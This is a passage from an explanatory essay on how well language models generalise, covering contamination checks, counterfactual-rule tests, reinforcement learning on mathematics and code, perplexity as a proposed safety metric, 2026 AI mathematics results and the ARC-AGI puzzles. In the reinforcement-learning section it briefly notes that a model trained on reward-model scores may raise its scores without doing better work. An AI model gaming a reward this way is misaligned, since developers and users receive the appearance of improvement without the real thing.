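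The examples probably do different things in different tasks. A few trivia questions with their answers contain no information about the next answer, so they can only show the model what kind of reply to give. The word puzzles can teach it a rule. Brown and colleagues describe a spectrum from recognising a task seen in training to learning one from scratch, and say that where GPT-3 falls on it may vary by task. Kirsch and colleagues found much the same range in small networks, which used examples to identify known tasks until they had trained on thousands of tasks, and could then learn new ones.

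### How much GPT-3 had already read

Much of GPT-3's training text came from the web, where many tests and their answers are published. Brown and colleagues tried to remove this overlap before training, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. So they made a "clean" version of each test by leaving out every item that shared a run of about thirteen words with the training data. If GPT-3 had merely memorised answers, it should have scored lower on the clean version.

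The search flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the tests, but most scores barely changed when these were left out. One exception was the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to. The training data contained 132 of its 273 puzzles, in a different format, and GPT-3 scored 2.6% lower on the unflagged items. For three-digit addition, a separate search of the training data for the exact sums found only 17 out of 2,000. GPT-3 got 80.2% of these sums right, and its mistakes included failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating rather than looking up answers.

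The check makes simple copying an unlikely explanation for most of the scores. It cannot rule out coverage in the broader sense, because a search for shared words misses reworded questions and thousands of similar sums. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had the same problem with images.

Translation gives some reason to suspect coverage. About 93% of the words in GPT-3's training data were English. On a standard scale that compares a translation with human ones, GPT-3 scored 39.5 from Romanian into English and only 21.0 from English into Romanian. (Brown and colleagues think part of the gap may come from the way the model splits words into tokens, which OpenAI had designed for English.)

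This suggests another explanation for the abilities of large language models. They may generalise only to tasks similar to those in their training data, and that data may be so broad that few tasks differ much from it. More tests of the usual kind can't show which explanation is right, because a model with broad enough training data would pass those too.

### Changing the rules of familiar tasks

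Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tried to separate the two explanations by altering the rules of tasks that models already did well. They treated a task as a function *f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*), where *x* is the question and *w* is the set of conditions assumed in answering it, such as the number base. While ordinary tests change only *x*, Wu and colleagues changed *w* to conditions that were less common in text but called for the same reasoning.

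In base 9, for example, the digits run from 0 to 8 and each column is worth nine times the one to its right. To add 27 and 35, one starts with 7 and 5, which make twelve, or one nine and three left over, so one writes 3 and carries 1. With the carried 1, the left column adds up to 6, and the answer is 63. Anyone who understands carrying in base 10 can follow this, but a model that had only absorbed many base-10 sums would tend to give the base-10 answer, 62.

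A model could also fail because it did not follow the instruction about the base. Wu and colleagues therefore added a simpler question for each changed rule, such as which number comes after 28 in base 9 (30). They gave eleven tasks to four models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest. The table shows GPT-4's scores on five of the tasks when it was prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Change | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check question |
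|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a program returns | Lists start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises defy common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in a card game | One matching rule reversed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

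Guessing would score about 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 did barely better than chance once the pieces' starting positions changed. Its score on the logic task fell by only 16 points. Scores also depended on how common the changed rule was. When GPT-4 added numbers without working through steps, it scored 82.3% in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. Base 9 is closer to base 10, but base 8 is more common, and Wu and colleagues regard the gap as a sign of something like memorisation.

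Still, GPT-4 couldn't have got 38.6% of the base-9 sums right by guessing. Models that did better under the usual rules also tended to do better under the changed ones, which suggests some of the skill carried over. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can both reason and recite.

GPT-4 recovered much of the loss when given worked examples. Its base-9 score rose to 48.1% with one example, 79.7% with four and 88.4% with sixteen. Going from eight to sixteen examples added less than three points, so Wu and colleagues doubt that more would close the gap with base 10, where GPT-4 scored 99.9%.

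A drop in score could also mean that the changed task was harder. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and transposing a tune, another of the eleven tasks, may require recalling it in its usual key first. People would also stumble over base 9. Wu and colleagues hypothesise that people could get it right given enough time, but did not test this.

All four models date from early 2023, so these scores don't measure the current gap. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, which should help with a procedure like carrying in base 9. Rerunning the original test would not settle the question, because Wu and colleagues published their tasks and data, and a newer model may have trained on them. A fair test of a current model would need changed rules that nobody had written about before its training ended.

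### Armstrong's missing ability

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2026 that language models still lack what he calls strong generalisation. He means the mix of abilities that lets people work and plan in new situations, and pursue a goal without losing track of what is going on. These abilities include long-range planning, noticing anomalies, adapting one's picture of the world and connecting words to the things they stand for. He thinks people do all this half instinctively, so they cannot program it and don't notice when it is missing.

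He says its absence would explain several puzzles about language models:

- Experts get much more out of a model than amateurs do, because they supply the missing ability themselves and keep the model on track.
- A model can do impressive work and then make a stupid mistake. In Armstrong's view, the task was beyond it from the start, and it would have failed a little later if it had not failed there.
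- Models need enormous amounts of data and constant retraining, since each gap in what they know has to be filled separately.
- They have seemed to be on the verge of general intelligence since 2022, because people see an articulate system and take each failure for a small fault that someone will soon fix.
- They do well on almost any benchmark, including tests of long-range planning, without becoming general. He thinks they find the simplest pattern that passes the test.

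Each of these observations has other possible explanations. Experts get more out of most tools because they know what to ask for and can spot a bad result. Models might need retraining simply because their weights stay fixed after release. The sense that AI has been on the verge since 2022 is an impression that could persist through a lot of real progress.

Armstrong also offers a more direct test, based on the story that Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. One listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that the fellow is not a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener replies that the fellow fits the definition and that it would be wrong to exclude him. Armstrong asked Anthropic's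 model Claude Fable 5 who was right.

The model's answer agreed with the second listener. It identified the story of Plato and Diogenes and added that the first listener should have grabbed a plucked bird instead, but it did not mention that he might already be holding one. Armstrong thinks people judge a new situation by noticing that it does not fit their usual concepts, finding concepts that do, and then weighing those. He thinks models are good at the weighing, but says this one failed to check whether "human" was the right concept.

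One prompt given to one model is weak evidence. Armstrong admits that the wording was misleading, as he intended, but he does not report testing it on people. Many people might also assume that a "fellow" who is "a bit stupid" is a man. A better experiment would use many such descriptions, some with a hidden false assumption and some without, and compare several models with people who had not heard the story.

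The idea of strong generalisation is also hard to test because it combines so many abilities. A model could improve greatly at planning and still count as lacking strong generalisation because it failed at something else. Measuring each ability separately would show whether models lack all of them together, as Armstrong's account seems to predict, or have some and lack others.

Even if he is right, strong AI might not have to wait for this ability. Armstrong grants that AI could become very powerful without it, and believes that many companies are trying to get there that way. That would be something like Ngo's task-based approach on an enormous scale, with coverage doing most of the work. Armstrong's main concern is with values. An AI that learns facts can check them against the world, but it has no such check on what people would want in a situation nobody has met, so he thinks it must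 be able to generalise human values. (He also hopes to sell systems that can do this.)

### Learning on the job

Whatever the cause of Armstrong's puzzles, the need for retraining reflects a real difference between current language models and people. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works for a user. It can use whatever is in the prompt, including notes that its harness (the software around it) has saved from earlier sessions, but this does not change its weights. With continual learning, the system would keep adjusting its weights as it worked and retain what it learned.

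Suppose the schoolteacher could form no new memories after starting at the hospital, but wrote everything down in a notebook and reread it each morning. She could avoid repeating many mistakes, but she would find it harder to develop a feel for which claims look wrong, because she could keep only what she had put into words, and the notebook would take longer to read every week. A language model that relies on its prompt is in much the same position. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, a few pages of text. Later models accept far longer prompts, but they still have to work from notes.

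Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a system cannot acquire continual learning by imitating people. Text mostly records what people say before and after they learn something, while the change happens in their brains. Byrnes also doubts that developers could add the ability later through further training. Others reply that developers already know how to update weights, since they do it throughout training, and stop at release mainly for practical reasons. For example, a firm whose model learned on the job would need its own copy, and would have to start again when the developer released a better model.

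Experiments give some support to both sides. AdA and the small regression networks learned new tasks well with their weights fixed, so in-context learning can be real learning. But GPT-4 had nearly stopped improving in base 9 after sixteen examples, while SIMA 2 learned to complete a whole set of tasks in an unfamiliar game after practice that changed its weights. None of these experiments tested the disputed question, which is how the two kinds of learning compare over months of the same office work.

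Updating the weights would also help little if the system needed many examples to learn a task. A colleague in a billing office who needed five hundred demonstrations where most people need five would be of little use, however well he remembered them. A system on its way to strong AI would have to learn from few examples and retain what it learned.

### What better prediction measures

OpenAI has published figures on how well its base models predict text, in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the date as 22 November 2026. Pachocki uses log-perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is

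−(1/*N*) × [ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>],

where *p*₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token before seeing it, and so on. Lower is better, and perfect prediction would score 0. If a model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, its log-perplexity on them would be about 0.95.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts the figure at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. Assuming natural logarithms, as in the formula, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the right token rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki links this number to new abilities: GPT-3 could learn from examples in its prompt, GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and the model at 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. He proposes that developers agree not to go below certain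 values until they can monitor their models better.

The results in mathematics count against the simplest version of the coverage explanation, since the solution to an open problem cannot have been in the training data, though the techniques for finding it may have been. But falling log-perplexity does not itself show that models are generalising more broadly. OpenAI measured log-perplexity on code from its internal codebase that it had kept out of training. Its models also train on other code, so the test mostly measures what Chollet calls local generalisation, which means handling new examples of a familiar kind. A model could improve on the test because its training data included more similar code.

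The measure is also an average that counts every token equally. Brown and colleagues had already named this as a weakness of training by prediction, because some tokens matter more than others. A model could get better at predicting brackets and variable names without getting better at finding the flaw in a program. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers have pointed out that a low score does not prove accuracy.

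A model's ability can also grow while its perplexity hardly changes. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and infers that OpenAI's progress since then came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models. OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI's success in mathematics may therefore owe as much to other improvements made over the same period as to better prediction.

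Comparing models also requires care, because splitting text into different tokens changes the score. One concern, reported by thezvi, is that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in its own method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test data and the same way of splitting text, and reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. To measure transfer, one could apply the same formula to a kind of text that was entirely absent from the training data, such as the complex Hindi in the fairer trial of Bergman's idea.

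## Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code

After pre-training, developers train a language model further on its own attempts at problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program, rather than a person, checks each attempt. Most of the problems come from mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Strong AI would also have to draft contracts, write well and plan projects, so it matters how much of the skill a model gains from checkable problems transfers to such work.

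### Attempt, check, reinforce

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, describe a typical version of the training, which they ran at the Chinese company Tencent:

1. The developer gives the model a problem with a known answer.
2. The model writes sixteen attempts, each with some reasoning and a final answer. The attempts differ because the software picks each token at random, using the model's probabilities.
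3. A checker compares each final answer with the known one. A match earns 1 and anything else earns −1, with a further 0.5 for laying out the reply correctly.
4. The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for all sixteen. It then adjusts the weights so that the tokens in better attempts become more likely and those in worse attempts less likely.
5. The updated model moves on to new problems.

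Suppose four of the sixteen attempts are right, and ignore the layout reward. The average reward is (4 − 12)/16 = −0.5, so each right attempt is 1.5 above average and each wrong one is 0.5 below. If all sixteen are wrong, each is average and the model learns nothing. Zeng and colleagues therefore had another model try each of more than 230,000 science and technology questions eight times. They threw out those it always or never got right, which left 125,798.

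The algorithm also limits how much the model can change in response to one batch of attempts. Let *A* be the amount by which an attempt beat the average, and let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. For each token, the algorithm adjusts the model to increase the smaller of ρ*A* and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*, where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, raising a token's probability by more than 20% brings no further benefit when the attempt was better than average.

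Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, even those in a wrong turn the model later corrected. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the OpenAI co-founder points out that a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps on a problem and learn nothing until it submits a solution. A value function, which estimates partway through how well an attempt is going, could give feedback earlier. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but thinks training could reach the same results more slowly without them.

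The method suits mathematics and code because step 3 needs an answer key or a set of tests, which a task such as writing a legal memo lacks. For such tasks, developers can train a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score whole replies, but the model trained on those scores may learn to raise them without doing better work. When Zeng and colleagues used a reward model on open-ended requests alone, the answers grew longer but the reasoning before them did not. They added a penalty for answers more than 512 tokens longer than their reasoning, and mixed in mathematics and science problems so that the habit of reasoning would carry over to the open-ended requests.

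### From mathematics to other subjects

Reinforcement learning seems to generalise better than imitation. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) compared reinforcement learning on mathematics with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy worked solutions. According to Zeng and colleagues, reinforcement learning generalised to a wide range of other domains, while supervised fine-tuning generalised much less.

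Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, show one way imitation can go wrong. They created false statements by removing a condition from true theorems. For example, any whole number that is even and a multiple of 3 is a multiple of 6. Without the word "even", the statement is false, and 3 is a counterexample. A program can check that a proposed counterexample meets the remaining conditions but not the conclusion.

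They first trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate 1,000 worked counterexamples. Its success on new false statements rose from 30% to 35%, which could be chance. But the share of true theorems that it recognised as true fell from 27% to zero, because it offered a counterexample to everything. Reinforcement learning then raised its success with counterexamples to 50% and its recognition of true theorems to 65%. The problems in this stage were also all false statements, so the model did not get better at recognising true theorems by practising on them. A model trained with partial credit for meeting some of the conditions found just as many counterexamples, but recognised only 34% of true theorems.

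The results so far are all within mathematics. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, gave models a tool for running Python code, trained them only on mathematics problems, and tested them on three collections of questions that included physics, biology and business. The average score on these rose from 44.7% to 53.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 51.8% to 62.0% for one with 32 billion. Giving the smaller model the tool without the training lowered its score to 38.7%, so it had to learn how to use the tool, and what it learned in mathematics helped in other subjects.

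The gains in mathematics were much larger. On the 2025 AIME, a hard American competition for school pupils, the smaller model's score rose from 1.1% to 36.7%. The broader tests also had short, checkable answers, and many of their questions needed calculation. A model that has learned to calculate by writing a program has an obvious advantage in chemistry, but perhaps not in judging whether a contract clause protects the client.

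### Checkable problems and open conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested transfer to tasks without a single right answer. Earlier comparisons had usually changed both the training questions and the type of reward, so it was hard to tell which mattered. Yin and colleagues varied them separately. They trained copies of the Qwen3-4B base model on 5,000 prompts each, taken from competition mathematics, web questions in many subjects, or ordinary chat requests. Some copies got their reward from a checker and others from a reward model that never saw a correct answer.

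| Training prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 43.4% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8% | 43.4% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 49.0% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Web questions, checker | 77.6% | 38.9% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
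| Web questions, reward model | 78.6% | 45.5% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 49.0% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The model trained on chat did about as well at mathematics as the one trained on mathematics, and the model trained on mathematics did about as well at programming as any of the others. Training on problems with checked answers also raised conversation scores a good deal, but on AlpacaEval 2 only to about half the score that chat training achieved. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in a model twice the size.

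The asymmetry arises partly because chat training was closer practice for the conversation tests than for mathematics. Both conversation tests use a language model to judge which of two replies is better, and a reward model trained on human preferences rewards much the same things. Chat training did keep its lead on these tests under a different judge and after a correction for length and formatting. But on this reading, the mathematics result is the surprising one, since the conversation result is what one would expect when a skill transfers only partly.

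Training on only about 1,000 chat requests raised the model's MATH500 score from 71.6% to 76.4%. Even a few thousand such requests can hardly have taught it much mathematics. More likely, the base model had already learned the mathematics from text and needed only some encouragement to reason carefully. Yin and colleagues found that mathematics training cut reasoning errors on MATH500 from 26.6% to 19.6% of answers, while badly formatted answers had been rare from the start. The training therefore did more than fix formatting, but it may mostly have drawn out an ability the model already had.

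Training on a wider variety of checkable problems did little to improve conversation. A model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems scored 29.9% on AlpacaEval 2. General-Reasoner, built on the same base model, trained on 46 times as many web questions from many subjects and scored 30.3%. This counts against the hope that a wider range of checked questions will eventually produce skill at unchecked ones, although all the questions were of one kind, with short final answers.

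Training on one domain could also undo part of what a model had gained in another. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on chat and then on mathematics, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%. Training in the opposite order produced the best MATH500 score of any of the smaller models, 83.2%, but an AlpacaEval 2 score of only 48.8%.

### Why the studies disagree

Other researchers found less transfer. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported large gains on tasks similar to the training tasks, but gains elsewhere were inconsistent and could vanish on tasks that required a different pattern of reasoning. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) covered six domains. Models improved at mathematics, code and science when trained on other domains, but mostly needed direct training to improve at logic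 puzzles, simulation and questions about tables.

Cheng and colleagues attribute this to pre-training. The web contains a vast amount of mathematics, code and science, so a base model has a lot of hidden ability in these subjects, and almost any training that encourages reasoning can bring it out. The model has seen far fewer puzzles like those in their logic tests, so it has less hidden ability to bring out. This explanation also fits Yin and colleagues' results. If it is right, some of the apparent transfer from mathematics to programming is programming ability the model already had from pre-training.

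The base model matters for the same reason. Zeng et al., Chen et al., Yin et al. and Zouak et al. all worked mainly with Alibaba's Qwen models, and models with different pre-training might respond differently. However, Zouak et al. also saw the collapse after imitation in Google's Gemma, and Yin et al. tried their method on a Llama model. Size seems to matter less within the range tested. Chen et al.'s larger model gained 10.2 points on the broader questions, and their smaller one gained 8.5.

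The studies also tested different things. Zeng and colleagues looked at how their models reasoned on open-ended requests, and report that training on such requests alone rarely led them to reason step by step. Yin and colleagues, who found that chat training helped in mathematics, measured mathematics scores and used a different reward model, so the two results may not conflict. Chance may also explain some results on small tests, such as the drop from 43.4% to 38.9% on GPQA's hardest set, which has only 198 questions, after training on web questions.

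None of these studies tested a model on weeks of legal work or on planning a project. Yin and colleagues list long tasks and extended reasoning among the things they left out. The experiments therefore show that skill can spread between subjects with short answers and partly into conversation, but they provide almost no evidence about the work of a lawyer or manager.

### New ability, or better use of the old

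If this training only brings out what a base model could already do, it cannot take a system much further than its pre-training did. Researchers examine this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Suppose a base model solves one problem on 10% of attempts and another on 1%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

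| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass@1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, a model trained by reinforcement learning can solve many more problems than its base model, but with 256 attempts the base model solves more. This is because training concentrates the model on approaches that usually worked and removes rare ones that could also succeed. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) reported this kind of reversal and concluded that such training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but does not enable it to reach new ones.

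Later results only partly answer them. Yin and colleagues' trained models beat the base model at every *k* up to 32 on ninety AIME problems, but a reversal might not appear until hundreds of attempts. In Zouak and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning raised the model's success on a first attempt from 35% to 50%, but its success within eight attempts only from 64% to 68%. Training seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, more than it taught the model to solve new ones. But the model also did well on other mathematics tests without training on them, which Zouak and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned a transferable skill.

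Tools offer another way past the base model's limits. Chen and colleagues cite the argument that a model confined to text is on an "invisible leash" because it can only find what it might already have written. A model that runs a program can get a result it would never have guessed.

The difference between adding an ability and sharpening an existing one also matters less as tasks get longer. If a proof takes twenty steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete about one proof in a million. If sharpening raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will complete more than a third. The original model could already do each step and could in principle have produced the whole proof, but nobody would have paid for a million attempts. For a developer who wants a system to finish long pieces of work, such sharpening is as good as a new ability.

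Reliability in one domain does not by itself give a system the initial ability it needs to improve in another. If the base model almost never drafts a good contract, there are few good attempts to reinforce.

### Whether to keep adding environments

Developers now build large numbers of environments, which are sets of automatically scored tasks. Sutskever says he hears that every company has teams producing them. He suspects that these teams take ideas from the public tests on which they want a new model to look good. If models also generalise poorly, this would explain why they do so much better on tests than in use. As an example of poor performance in use, he describes a model that introduces a second bug when fixing the first, then brings back the first when fixing the second.

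Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every known problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second will probably have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, only more so.

The comparison does not show that long practice makes anyone worse at other things, because a student who does very well after 100 hours was probably more able to begin with. Sutskever says as much when Patel asks what the second student has, answering that it is the "it" factor. The human studies of transfer also gave more weight to general ability than to training.

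Sutskever has a better argument for his claim that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Evolution might explain why people see and walk so well, because their ancestors needed those skills for millions of years. But programming is too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone specifically for it, and people still learn it quickly and reliably. He infers that people have a better method of learning, not just a better starting point. This does not quite follow, because evolution may have supplied general habits of thought, such as abstraction, that happen to suit programming. Even then, models would lack those habits, and training on more programming problems might not supply them.

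Patel suggests to Sutskever that developers could either keep adding environments until they have covered good judgement in software as well as competitions, or look for a method that learns from one environment and improves at others. Patel has since argued that models must generalise weakly if developers have to train them to use spreadsheets, web browsers and so on one at a time, since people do not rehearse every piece of office software before they start a job. Cost could also explain this practice. A developer can teach a model to use a spreadsheet once and sell the result to millions of users, which might be worth doing even if the model could have learned the skill at work.

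Mechanize, a company that builds reinforcement learning environments, forecasts a jump in generalisation like GPT-3's once developers train models on thousands of varied environments instead of a few narrow ones. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) compares current reinforcement learning to language models before GPT-3, when developers fine-tuned a model for each task and the skills carried over poorly to other tasks.

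Small networks that predicted shop bills switched from memorising to a general method once they had enough tasks, and DeepMind's AdA did better on new games after training on a larger pool. A jump in generalisation is therefore possible, and modest transfer from a few domains would not rule it out. But in both cases the new tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks. The varied text used to train GPT-3 was already on the web, whereas somebody has to build each environment. Mechanize also has a commercial interest in the forecast. That forecast would be more convincing if a developer kept the total number of attempts fixed, spread them over ten, a hundred and then a thousand kinds of work, and found steady improvement on a kind left out of all three.

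### Open problems in mathematics

The most impressive results so far come from mathematics, the domain that suits this training best. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the released model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite. Scientific American reports that the company said it had certified the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

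OpenAI followed this in October with 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* says they contain hundreds of solutions to open problems and some partial progress, and that confirming them could take time. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

Claude also made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The conjecture is that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%, as a by-product of a failed attempt to resolve the whole hypothesis. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the work, and Claude and another employee produced a version in Lean.

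On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis. He had worked on it with Claude for six weeks and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof uses a technique that fails for whole numbers, so Alpöge found a chain of transformations to replace the technique, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

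A day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics) certified both that each step of the proof follows from the last and that the theorem at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement, which expresses "full confidence" in the proof.

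They ran several independent checkers, which was sensible because the security company Trail of Bits had shown in September that stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 would accept a false proof (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* reports that a log kept by Andrew Sutherland at MIT listed some repeat checks as still running on 22 November. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told The New York Times that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" the proof was right. thezvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

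Claude cannot have memorised the answer to an open problem, so solving one shows generalisation, but only within mathematics. A proof in Lean is about as easy to check as any work can be, and the model can use the checker while solving a problem as well as in training. It can try thousands of approaches, discard those that fail and build on those that pass. A lawyer drafting a contract has no such check for each clause, and may wait years for a court to rule on one.

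Another of Claude's results shows how heavily this work can rely on known mathematics. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in the process. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the main ideas were already in print. Claude translated them, without gaps, into a form that a computer could check.

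It is harder to tell how much reinforcement learning contributed. The accounts of the Riemann proof describe the mathematics and how it was checked, but not how Anthropic trained the model. Alpöge also chose the approach, and another user could not expect to get a proof by typing the question into the public version of Claude.

### Whether the same models improved elsewhere

Testing whether skill in mathematics transferred to other work would require comparing a model that found a proof with its predecessor on law, writing and planning. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for the most famous result. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement did not name the version of Claude. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from an unreleased model, so users could not test it on other work either.

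The remaining evidence is mostly the opinions of people who use the released models every day, and these are mixed. In the weeks after the Riemann proof, thezvi found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than earlier models but less useful in many ways, and kept working mainly with Claude Opus 5.5. He also considers AI systems remarkably bad at writing, while Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, called Google's Gemini Neon great at it. These are impressions of different products, and a model can become less pleasant to use for reasons unrelated to how well it generalises.

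The journalist Kelsey Piper gave several models the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel, which they could not reproduce from memory, and asked them to continue it. She found that they wrote better when she told them to predict what came next than when she told them to write. This was an informal test by one reader, but it suggests that the models had learned more about good prose from pre-training than they showed when asked for it. Developers can use a checker to draw out a model's hidden ability in mathematics, but they have nothing nearly as dependable for prose.

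## The ARC-AGI puzzles and games

To find out how well a system generalises, researchers need tasks that its developers could not have prepared it for. In 2019, Chollet published a collection of puzzles for this purpose, now known as ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he started with Mike Knoop, added harder puzzles in March 2025 (ARC-AGI-2) and a set of games in March 2026 (ARC-AGI-3). AI systems took about five years to do well on the original puzzles, sixteen months on the harder ones and less than six months on the games. Either systems have become much better at handling new tasks, or developers have become better at preparing them for this kind of test.

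### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. In simplified form, his measure is

intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill × difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Skill is how well the system does the task after practice. Difficulty is how far the system has to generalise from what it practised. Prior knowledge is the information about the task that the system has before practising, and experience is the practice it gets.

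Suppose two programs each start with 10 units of prior knowledge and reach a skill of 0.8 on a task of difficulty 1. The first needs 10 units of experience and the second needs 990. They score 0.8/20 = 0.04 and 0.8/1,000 = 0.0008, so by this measure the first program is fifty times as intelligent.

The full formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can calculate in general, so the formula is mainly a guide to designing tests. Chollet's puzzles require very little prior knowledge and supply very little experience, so that a high score should come mostly from generalising.

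Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids. In one puzzle, green lines run across a black input grid, and some of them form closed loops. In the output, the cells inside each loop have turned yellow and nothing else has changed. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and has to produce the output with every cell correct. A rule such as "turn cells next to green ones yellow" would fail because cells just outside a loop also touch green, so the test-taker has to notice that some cells are enclosed.

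Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising earlier puzzles should not help. People find the original puzzles easy and solve one in about 30 seconds on average. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private set and together solved all of it.

### From program search to reasoning models

The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning program tried combinations of handwritten grid operations until one turned every example input into its output. It solved about 20% of the private puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that over the next four years, developers scaled up base language models more than 10,000-fold, yet the best scores reached only about 34%.

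In the 2024 competition, test-time training raised the score to 53.5%. (Another team reached 55.5% but did not publish its solution.) With this technique, a model trains briefly on the puzzle it is about to answer:

1. The software hides the output of one example pair and treats it as a question.
2. It makes many more such questions by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the examples.
3. It adjusts the model's weights until the model predicts the hidden outputs well.
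4. The adjusted model answers the real question.
5. The software restores the original weights before the next puzzle.

The model therefore learns a little from each puzzle, in the way Byrnes and others think language models need to learn on the job, but it then loses what it learned.

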